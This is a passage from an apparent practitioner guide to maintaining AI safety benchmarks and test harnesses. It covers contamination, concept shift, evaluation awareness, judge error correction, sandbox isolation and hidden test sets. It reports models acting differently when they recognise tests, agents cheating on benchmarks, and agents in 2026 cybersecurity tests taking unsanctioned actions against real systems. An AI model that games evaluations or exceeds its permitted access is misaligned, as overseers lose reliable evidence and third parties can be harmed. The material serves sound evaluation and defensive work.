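A long verbatim match is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training, since it could hardly guess a comment's exact wording. It is weaker evidence that seeing the benchmark raised the score, because the model might have solved the problem anyway, or may have learned the fix from the public Django code without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but did not estimate how many points this added.

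If the probe finds nothing, that proves much less. The questioner may have asked the wrong things, the developer may have trained the model not to recite, or the model may have learned from a paraphrase. OpenAI reports no error rates for its probe, so readers can't tell how many contaminated problems it misses or how many clean ones it flags.

Other methods have similar gaps. Akhtar and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 and Claude could fill in missing parts of test questions with suspiciously high accuracy. But a model can guess a stock phrase without having seen the question. A benchmark developer can put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in the files so that AI developers can filter them out of training data. A model that can complete the string has probably seen the file, but the string doesn't help if somebody has copied the questions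 without it. If the platform has a calibrated item bank, comparing a system's pattern of answers with the known difficulty of the items can add evidence.

In a safety test, it matters more whether the model behaves as safely on prompts it has not seen than whether it can recite the published ones. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 98% of 200 published prompts, but to only 90% of 200 new prompts the tester writes on the same risks. The gap is about 3.4 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, but the new prompts may be harder. To find out, the tester can run both sets on an older model whose training ended before the published set came out. If that model does equally well on both, the sets are probably about equally hard, and the chatbot's familiarity with the published prompts becomes the more likely explanation. The tester should then rely on the score from the new prompts.

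Answers can also leak during a test if the system has access to the web. In the revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that a better detection method found three more questions in BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version, Anthropic found 11 such solutions, blocked the leaks and reran the questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct. Rerunning the questions, where practical, is fairer than marking the answers wrong, because the system may not have needed the leak.

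### Concept shift

A test can reflect an outdated idea of the harm even if its items are well made and the model has never seen them. When this happens, people who deal with current cases usually disagree with the answer key. For example, users may complain about responses that the test counts as safe. In Britain, "gammon" used to mean only ham but is now also a political insult, and an older hate-speech test may omit the insult or label it harmless.

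*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested whether good results on older hate-speech benchmarks carry over as language changes. Twenty models classified English text as toxic or respectful, so the study tested them as judges or filters.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues first tested models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. For each year, they calculated an F1 score for hateful posts, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. They did the same for non-hateful posts. Most models got worse at hateful posts and better at non-hateful ones. For example, mT0-large went from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful posts and from 0.55 to 0.63 on non-hateful ones. The researchers suggest that models rely on older associations between words and miss newer ones.

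But the published scores suggest a simpler explanation for much of this, which is that hateful posts became rarer in the sample. One model, FLAN-T5-small, had an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, so it was in effect labelling everything non-hateful. The F1 of such a model on non-hateful posts depends only on the mix of posts. That score rose from 0.67 to 0.83, which implies that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%. When hateful posts become rarer, a larger share of a model's flags are mistakes, so its F1 on hateful posts falls even if its ability has not changed.

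If mT0-large had caught the same share of hateful posts in 2022 as in 2017, and wrongly flagged the same share of non-hateful posts, its two scores would have been about 0.38 and 0.63, which is almost exactly what it got. For GPT-4o, the best model in the experiment, the same calculation gives a fall on hateful posts from 0.76 to about 0.63. The actual score was 0.60, so changes in language could explain only about 0.03 of the drop.

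The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing sentences in pairs. Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared 341 sentences with versions in which a newly coined word replaced an ordinary one without changing the meaning. A reliable model should give both versions the same label. Six of the 20 models changed the label in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Some of these labels might have changed after any rewording, even without a new word. The experiment also tests only new words for the same meaning, not changes in what people consider hateful.

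Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' rankings in the two experiments with their rankings on four established benchmarks. The eight correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.19, and the team concluded that the older benchmarks are unreliable predictors. But all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, and one reaches 0.53. The established benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.36 on average, but with 20 models, the interval for a single correlation of that size would also include zero. The study therefore didn't detect a link between models' rankings on old benchmarks and on newer language, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

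A tester can check for concept shift by giving experts a random sample of old items to label again, without showing them the old labels. Experts also disagree with each other. The three annotators in the second experiment reached a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The new labels suggest a shift only if they differ from the old ones more than the experts differ among themselves. Relabelling can't reveal harms that the old items never covered, so the tester should also check recent complaints and incidents for any that match no item. When comparing a judge across years, it is better to report the share of harmful cases it catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, because neither depends directly on the mix of harmful and harmless cases.

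If the concept has shifted, the tester corrects the labels, adds items and updates the judge's criteria. Scores on the revised test are not directly comparable with earlier scores.

### Evaluation awareness

Even a current and uncontaminated test can give misleading results if the system recognises that it is being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of its models is better at recognising tests. The models detect synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour.

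The simplest way to measure awareness is to count the transcripts in which the model writes that it may be in a test. This misses models that recognise the test without saying so. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for signs of recognition there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model studied distinguished between evaluation and deployment in at least some of its layers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

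Anthropic's measure for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses internal evidence. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of a simulated situation, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the system card:

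| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

Other recent reports have similar findings. Anthropic found significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI's system card reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, thezvi describes that model's awareness as much higher, with mixed evidence on how much it matters. The developers use different tests and definitions, so their figures can't be used to rank the companies.

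A tester can't tell from an awareness rate how far to adjust a safety score. cheema complains that, in the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that awareness and reasoning about grading had "only modest behavioral effects".

The usual worry is that a system behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose the retailer's chatbot suspects this in 60% of test attempts, and responds safely in 99% of those and 90% of the rest. It would score 95.4% and pass a 95% threshold. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real conversations and the same rates hold, it would respond safely in 90.9% of them, well below the threshold.

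OpenAI found the opposite in a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published on 3 November 2026 and also described by Infobae. The study tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' output described the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

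Their explanation is that some models misunderstood the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting *prompt injection* (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads). A model that expects a trick may well mistake a genuine warning for one. But Hsu and Arnesen did not assign these beliefs at random, so harder cases could have caused both the wrong guess and the failure. They also caution that the test cases only approximately match real ones and that six models is a small sample.

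If a system recognises a test and passes it, the result shows that it can behave safely but is weaker evidence that it will do so in real use. A failure also needs interpreting, since the system may have failed because it misjudged the test's purpose. Some evaluators have decided that a model's awareness of being tested left them too little evidence to report. According to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and murder, because Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised them as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model too often said that it was being tested.

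A tester with no access to the model's internals can compare pass rates between transcripts that mention a test and those that don't, although the second group may include cases where the model recognized the test without saying so. It is more informative to remove the details that gave the test away, such as an implausible company name or a tool that returns inconsistent data, and run the same items again. If the pass rate changes, the original score partly reflected those details. The deployer can also check the result against similar cases in its own logs, with users' permission. If a gap remains between the test result and the evidence from real use, the report should give them separately, and the deployer should monitor the system more closely after release.

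### Summary of the checks

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The leading scores are close together and near the maximum | Differences among weaker systems | Keep the test for regressions and add harder items |
| Broken items | Strong systems keep failing an item, or every system passes it | Faults in items that nobody reviewed | Repair or remove items and rescore earlier systems |
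| Contamination | The system recites items or does much worse on new ones | Training on paraphrases | Rely on new items of similar difficulty |
| Concept shift | Current experts disagree with the old labels | Harms that no old item covers | Update the labels, items and judge's criteria |
| Evaluation awareness | The system mentions a test or behaves differently in real use | Silent recognition | Remove the giveaway details, rerun and compare with real use |

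## Designing the platform to survive a change of model architecture

A test can pass all five checks and still be of little use for the next system if developers have changed how that system works. The simplest safety tests send one typed prompt and score one typed reply. Many systems now also reason before they answer, take images as input, search documents, use tools or sit behind filters. *Architecture* here means this whole arrangement, including the model's own design. An operator who has built the platform as a single program may have to rebuild all of it after each such change, whereas one who has built it from separate parts can replace some and keep the others.

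### What each change broke

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before it replies. A harness made for chat may keep only the reply. That hardly matters when the test is a single question, but over many turns the harness has to pass the earlier reasoning back to the model, or the model must work everything out again at each step. Connectors also need changing, because providers package reasoning in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, maintains an open-source testing framework called Inspect. Its change log includes a fix for Claude models that failed with an error about their reasoning when an agent's tools changed. The test items and the requirement can stay the same. The judge can also stay the same unless users can see the reasoning, in which case it has to grade the reasoning too.

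When a model accepts images and audio, the tester needs new test items, because typed items don't cover a harmless question that becomes dangerous next to a particular photograph. The connector has to send the file to the model, and the judge has to receive it too. A judge that receives only the words "Yes, you can mix those two" can't tell whether the photograph showed flour and sugar or two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas. The requirement stays the same, and the tester still needs the typed items because people still type questions.

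An application that retrieves documents can give a different answer after someone edits one of them. The tester needs a dated copy of the document store, and the harness has to record which passages the application retrieved. Without that record, the tester can't tell whether a wrong refund deadline came from the model, the search or an outdated policy page. The test questions can be reused when the documents change, but each expected answer is correct for only one version of the documents.

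Agents that use tools over a long run require the most new work. The harness has to let the agent act, show it the result and repeat, up to a set limit. The agent also needs an environment to act in. As the gym-class example showed, the judge has to examine what the agent did as well as its final message. The tester can keep the requirement and can often reuse the situations from the old test items.

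Older tests have no category for a prompt that a filter blocks before it reaches the model. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful prompts, the filter blocks 120, and the model answers the other 80, eight of them unsafely. The application responds safely to 192 of the 200 prompts, or 96%. But a harness that treats blocked prompts as technical errors and drops them will report 72 out of 80, or 90%. A tester who credits all 192 safe responses to the model will overrate it, because 120 of the prompts never reached it.

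The connector therefore has to return "blocked" as a separate outcome, and the report should give both figures. The items, judge and requirement can stay the same. Even the 90% figure is only a rough guide to what would happen if attackers got past the filter, because the filter probably stopped the most blatant prompts.

### Writing the requirement and separating the parts

The requirement can outlast every other part of a test if the tester writes it as a harm under stated conditions. An example is "When a customer asks for help in getting money by deception, with the normal filters on, the system gives no material help and takes no step towards the fraud." This works equally well for a chatbot, a voice assistant or an agent. "The reply is a refusal" is a worse requirement because it describes an output format. It would fail a chatbot that answers a suspicious question by explaining how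 to recognise a scam, and pass an agent that refuses in words after sending the money.

It also makes scoring harder. A few lines of code can find the words "I can't help with that", but to decide what counts as material help, the tester needs written criteria, a more capable judge and experts, who will probably disagree about some cases. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that automation leads testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. It advises them to treat the choice to automate as a separate design decision.

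Inspect shows what separate parts look like in practice. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, each test is a *task* with three components:

- a *dataset*, which holds the items, each with an input and a target (the ideal answer or guidance for marking);
- a *solver*, which produces the response, either with one call to the model or with an agent that takes many turns;
- a *scorer*, which marks the response by comparing text, asking a model or applying the tester's own code.

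The tester names the model separately when starting the run, and Inspect has connectors for more than 20 providers. If the agent runs code, the task also specifies a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for that code. In the terms used so far, the solver is part of the harness, the scorer is the judge and the sandbox is part of the test environment.

The institute's examples of a chat test and an agent test have different datasets, solvers and scorers, but use the same connectors, log format and program for viewing results. The chat test asks short factual questions. Its solver calls the model once, and another call to a model marks the answer. In the agent test, the system has to find a piece of text hidden on a practice computer. Its solver is a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and looks at the result. The task also adds a sandbox, and a simple rule checks whether the submitted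 answer contains the hidden text. Moonshot also keeps its connectors, datasets, prompt templates and metrics separate, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

A default setting can connect parts of the platform that look separate. Inspect's standard scorer for factual answers uses the model under test as the judge unless the tester names another. If the retailer replaced its model and left that setting alone, it would also replace the judge, and nobody could tell which of the two had changed the score. The tester should always name a judge and use the same one for both models.

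A modular platform also needs continual upkeep. Inspect's recent fixes include one for long answers from Google's Gemini models that stopped at an output limit. If such a limit cuts off an answer before its harmful part, the judge will pass it, so a faulty connector can make a system look safer than it is. Adopting a shared framework spreads the upkeep over many users. The UK AI Security Institute reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because it would have needed months to build some of the features itself. The institute has an interest in reporting this, but the saving is plausible. However, a mistake in a shared framework affects the results of everyone who uses it.

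Each part should have its own version number. The International Network recommends *semantic versioning*, in which a number such as 2.1.3 has three levels. The first changes when the design changes significantly, the second after additions or adjustments, and the third after bug fixes. A result could then carry the label "items 2.1.0, harness 3.0.2, judge 1.4.0". Even a bug fix can change scores, as the one for Gemini might, so it is worth running one unchanged reference system before and after every update. This takes time and money, and frequent updates leave fewer results that a reader can compare directly.

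### What each run should record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network's guidance, published in July, builds on it and still links to the draft. Both are voluntary. The Network leaves refusal tests and most questions about agents outside its scope, but its advice on records suits them just as well. It asks evaluators to keep:

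- the version of the model and the name of the provider, since two providers can run the same model with different limits or numerical precision;
- the identifier of the exact code that ran the test (the commit hash);
- the prompt templates, scoring configuration and model settings, including how much reasoning effort the model could use;
- whether the safeguards were on or off, and why;
- complete logs of what the system received, produced and did, and separate logs of the judge's work;
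- a note of whether the run was for debugging, for tuning or for the final result.

For an application like the retailer's, the tester should add the versions of the documents, tools and filters, because the same model can behave differently when any of them changes.

Complete logs let a tester score old responses again without rerunning the system. Inspect has a command for this, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains that the command adds the new scores next to the old ones unless the user chooses to overwrite them. Suppose the retailer's old judge gave the January chatbot 97%, and a new judge gives the October chatbot 94%. If the new judge gives the January responses 93%, the chatbot has improved by a point, and the apparent drop is due to the stricter judge.

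People also find things in transcripts that a score doesn't show. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used Inspect transcripts to look for cheating in its own tests of agents. It gave LLM reviewers a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples, and an extra category for anything new. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about the UK institute's practice, adds that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether a better-adapted agent could have solved more tasks.

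Storage can be expensive. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, a log can reach several gigabytes, although a newer format shrinks the logs of typical agent tests to about a tenth of the size. Inspect keeps images by default. Users can switch this off, but a future judge may then be unable to mark the items that included images. Inspect stores the raw exchange with the provider only for the first few calls and for errors, unless the tester asks for all of them. When someone corrects a score by hand, Inspect can record the author and the reason and keep the earlier value. The retailer also has to decide who may read transcripts from real customers and when to delete them.

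A new judge re-scoring old runs can only use what the old harness recorded. It can't show how the January chatbot would have behaved with tools it didn't have.

### Moving a fraud test from a chatbot to an agent

Suppose the retailer has a test called "refuses to help with fraud", made up of 200 typed requests, such as one for a letter that tricks pensioners into paying a fee. The judge passes a reply if the chatbot refuses. The retailer then replaces the chatbot with an agent that can send emails and make payments.

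| Part | In the chatbot test | In the agent test | Kept or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The reply is a refusal | No material help and no step towards the fraud | Rewritten once, then kept |
| Connector | Sends text and returns text | Also passes on tool calls and their results | Replaced |
| Items | 200 requests | The same requests, plus scenarios with a mailbox, accounts and an instruction | Kept and extended |
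| Harness | One prompt and one reply | A loop with tools and a limit on steps | Replaced |
| Environment | None | Imitation email and payment services | New |
| Judge | Reads the reply | Checks emails and payments, then reads the transcript | Replaced for the scenarios |
| Threshold | 95% safe | Stricter, because money can leave an account | Reconsidered |

In one of the new scenarios, a user might tell the agent to email customers a false notice that the company's bank details have changed. When the run ends, a simple rule checks the imitation mail server for that notice and the payment service for unexpected transfers. The rule can't recognise a fraudulent draft that the agent saved but didn't send, so an LLM also reads the transcript.

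The old test had two outcomes, but the new one needs at least three: the agent declined, it tried and failed, or it succeeded. An agent that looks for the payment tool and can't work out how to use it has done no damage, but it hasn't behaved safely either. If the tester counts that attempt as a pass, a more capable model that is equally willing to commit fraud will seem less safe. The test also needs some legitimate tasks, such as paying a real invoice, so that an agent that refuses everything doesn't get a perfect score.

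While building the new harness, the tester will adjust the instructions and tools until the agent works properly. The International Network advises making these adjustments on separate items from those used for the final score. It suggests, as a starting point, two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 scenarios, that would leave 40 to 60 for the score, and even 60 scenarios have only a 45% chance of revealing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. The Network says the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a tester who only has to get the tools working could tune on 20 scenarios and keep 180 for the score.

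If the chatbot scored 97% and the agent scores 91% on the new scenarios, the two scores aren't comparable, because the items, harness and judge have all changed along with the system. Two more runs can help explain the difference. In the first, the tester gives the agent the original 200 requests, with its tools connected, and uses one judge for both systems' written replies. This shows whether the agent gives more help with fraud in its replies than the chatbot did, although the tester should still check the email and payment services for any actions the agent took.

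The second puts the chatbot's old model into the new harness, if that model can use the tools. If the old model scores 90% on the new scenarios, the new model is probably no worse than the old one. The lower score then comes from the harder test and the added ways to do harm. The retailer still has to deal with the 9% of scenarios that the agent failed, but switching back to the old model wouldn't help.

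### The harness is part of the measurement

The retailer can't avoid a change of harness, and the choice of a new one can change a score greatly even if the model and the items stay the same. ARC-AGI-3, a test of ability in which the player faces unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, provides the clearest recent example. In September 2026, the foundation behind the test published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

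The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they fit in the context window (*compaction*).

The two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning effort the model could use. The 62.7% is from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". The full results allow a fairer comparison:

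| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At "max" reasoning effort, the harness makes a difference of about 36 percentage points. The model did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at "max". The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, at about $17,000 against $26,000 for the "max" runs.

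OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its article *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from higher scores and used the article to recommend its own programming interface, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

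Readers can easily lose track of which harness produced a score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, which produced the 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement but well short of the maximum.

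The right harness depends on what the tester wants to know. The International Network says that evaluators should always score outputs the same way, but that how strictly they standardise prompts and settings depends on the test's purpose. A tester comparing models on equal terms needs a common harness. A tester measuring how much harm a skilled user could do with a model should use whichever harness gets the best performance from it. A tester deciding whether a product is safe to release should use a harness that works the way the product does.

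Suppose a user starts a long session by telling the retailer's agent never to pay a new supplier without asking. If the product drops old messages, the agent may lose that instruction and pay a new supplier without asking. A test that uses compaction might preserve the instruction and miss the problem. If the product uses compaction and the test drops old messages, the test may report a failure that customers would never see.

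Using the provider's own features also leaves transcripts incomplete. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so it couldn't check later why the model made a particular move, and neither could a safety tester in the same position. The tester may have to choose between a realistic run and a more complete record, or do some runs of each kind.

### How a judge ages and how to correct its errors

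The judge can distort a score just as much. Like the hate-speech classifiers, it can also become less useful without getting any worse, because a larger share of its flags are mistakes when unsafe responses become rarer. Two rates describe its accuracy. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of safe responses that it passes. If *p* is the true share of unsafe responses, the share that the judge flags is, on average,

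*q* = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *p*)

The first term counts the unsafe responses that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the formula gives these results:

| True unsafe rate | Rate the judge reports | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.6% | 92% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 71% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

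This judge is accurate enough for a model that fails one time in five, but for a model that fails one time in a hundred, the measured failure rate is nearly three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flags are wrong. If developers then halve the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from 2.9% to 2.5%, so a real improvement may look like chance. At this specificity, a perfectly safe system would get about 32 flags on the 1,600 prompts in GovTech's Litmus, so the agency's rule of investigating even one failure in high-stakes cases would create a lot of unnecessary work.

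If the tester knows both accuracy rates, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect diagnostic test. For a reported rate of 2.93%, it gives (0.0293 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01, or 1%. Chance or a wrong value for specificity can make the result negative. In that case the tester should report zero with a margin of error and recheck the judge.

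Testers have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample of responses that people have labelled without seeing its verdicts. The responses should come from the current system, because a judge that was accurate on short, blunt replies may do worse on long and subtle ones. If specificity has fallen to 97% but the tester still uses 98%, a true rate of 1% would be estimated as about 2.1%.

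The sample also has to be large. When unsafe responses are rare, most of the error in the correction comes from the estimate of specificity, whose standard error is √(Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*) for *m* safe responses with human labels. With 200 of them, the 95% margin is about 1.9 percentage points, which is wider than the 1% the tester wants to measure. With 2,000, it is about 0.6 points. Estimating sensitivity requires unsafe examples, and a random sample of 2,000 responses would contain only about 20. The tester may have to collect more from red teaming, although these may be easier or harder for the judge to classify than ordinary failures.

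If the judge flags few responses, people can read all of those and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 1% of 2,000 responses are unsafe. The judge flags about 59, and readers find that about 19 of those are unsafe. They also read 300 of the 1,941 unflagged responses and find none unsafe. They can then be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged responses, or 19, are unsafe, which puts the true rate for all 2,000 between about 1% and 1.9%. This takes about 359 readings and requires no assumptions about the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

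Besides the human check, which IMDA also asks for, the International Network suggests using several judges or a technique called *prediction-powered inference*. In the simplest form of this technique, people label a random sample of the responses, and the tester subtracts the judge's unsafe rate in that sample from the human rate. The tester then adds the difference to the judge's unsafe rate over all responses. If the judge flags 2.9% of all responses, and the human rate in the sample is two percentage points lower than the judge's, the estimate is 0.9%. All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If experts often disagree about what is unsafe, as the annotators in the hate-speech study did, the tester should report how often.

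### Checking the isolation again

A newer model may escape a test environment that contained an older one. In Inspect, the main program stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, everything in the sandbox therefore happens through a command from Inspect. The institute acknowledges that an agent might one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

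Its protocol classifies isolation in three ways. *Tooling* isolation limits what the model can use, *host* isolation stops it from taking over the computer that runs the sandbox, and *network* isolation controls which outside systems it can reach. The toolkit offers simple containers for getting started and separate virtual machines for high-risk tests. Stronger isolation takes more work to set up and can make a test less realistic, so the institute leaves the choice to the people responsible for each test. They should revisit it whenever the model becomes more capable, gains a tool or runs with its safeguards off.

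Besides the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several evaluations in 2026 showed why. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models with internet access. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations when it disclosed the incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

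On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual transfers of data out of the institute's research systems during a routine test. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of those runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, with 19 such actions in total. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute said that Anthropic's model did not escape its sandbox and that it found no real-world harm.

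Stronger barriers would have helped in the cases that Anthropic disclosed, but not in the institute's, where the agents misused access they were supposed to have. Testers therefore have to check whether the barriers work and whether the permitted access is still acceptable for the model they are about to test. They also need to monitor outgoing traffic themselves, since the organisations on the other end may not notice an intrusion.

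The institute changed its evaluation protocols after the incident, MLex reported. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its own, according to Reuters. It resumed both with more controls, including a classifier that monitors models in real time. Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misconduct this serious, and it has added tests for such behaviour. In one of them, the agent gets a deliberately misconfigured security challenge that has no solution within the permitted limits. A scorer that rewards only solutions would therefore fail an agent that safely stays within those limits.

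## Maintaining a fixed benchmark: hidden items, new versions and retirement

A fixed benchmark gives every system the same questions and scores the answers the same way, so a buyer can compare two chatbots, a developer can see whether this year's model is safer than last year's, and an outsider can repeat the run to check the result. Red teaming doesn't allow such comparisons. If a red team finds eight weaknesses in one system and three in another, the first system may be less safe, or the team may have spent longer on it.

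These comparisons depend on the questions staying the same, yet maintainers have to replace questions that leak, turn out to be faulty or go out of date. They can keep most of the comparisons if they prepare from the start:

1. Write more items than the test needs, and divide them at random into a practice set, a hidden set for official results and a reserve.
2. Give the items, judge and scoring rule version numbers, and store every response.
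3. Choose a few systems whose weights the maintainers can keep, and run them at every release.
4. Check regularly for saturation, broken items, contamination, concept shift and evaluation awareness.
5. When items have to change, run the same systems on the old and new versions and publish the difference.
6. Tell users what they can still conclude from the old results.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts and confidential judge

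AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that Moonshot includes, shows how the first steps work. It tests general-purpose chatbots with single prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified medical or legal advice. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Developers can use the practice set to look for problems, while MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for grading.

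Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and adds an excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither kind imitates an expert attacker. Three suppliers wrote the prompts under contracts that forbid them to sell the prompts to anyone else. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a tenth of the practice set is public and the rest is available on request, although MLCommons says on its website that all 12,000 practice prompts are public.

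The practice and official prompts are random draws from the same pool, so they should be about equally hard, which makes overfitting easy to detect. If a chatbot gives unsafe responses to 1% of the practice prompts and 2% of the official ones, the gap is more than six standard errors, and the most likely explanation is that its developer trained it on the practice prompts. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set if the official prompts leak.

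Scale AI took the same precaution with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with a US government centre for AI standards. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's Max Fenkell said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments therefore need tests that models have not been trained on.

But hidden items make a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders can't look for faulty prompts in AILuminate's official set or repeat an official run on their own. Secrecy also weakens with use, because a tester who reaches a model through its provider's servers has to send the provider the prompts. Akhtar and colleagues' results suggest that secrecy may also do little against saturation, since a model can improve without having seen the questions.

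MLCommons keeps the judge secret too. The judge is an *ensemble*, a group of models whose verdicts are combined into one by a rule. Some are open safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on human-labeled responses, and others are general-purpose LLMs with written instructions. If a developer knew the exact combination, it could use the same judge to filter its chatbot's responses, and the chatbot would get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, even though this causes more false alarms.

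Developers who advertise their results may not tune a system to refuse the benchmark's topics selectively, and the product must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the system that MLCommons tested. A violation can lead to a permanent ban from the benchmark.

### What happens to a grade when the reference changes

AILuminate turns the share of unsafe responses into one of five grades. Four of them depend on a ratio:

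S* = unsafe rate of the system ÷ unsafe rate of the reference

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two safest "accessible" systems (models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters) and using the worse of their scores. The table shows how the grades work for two example reference rates.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe rate if the reference is at 2% | Unsafe rate if the reference is at 1% |
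|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | up to 0.1% | up to 0.1% |
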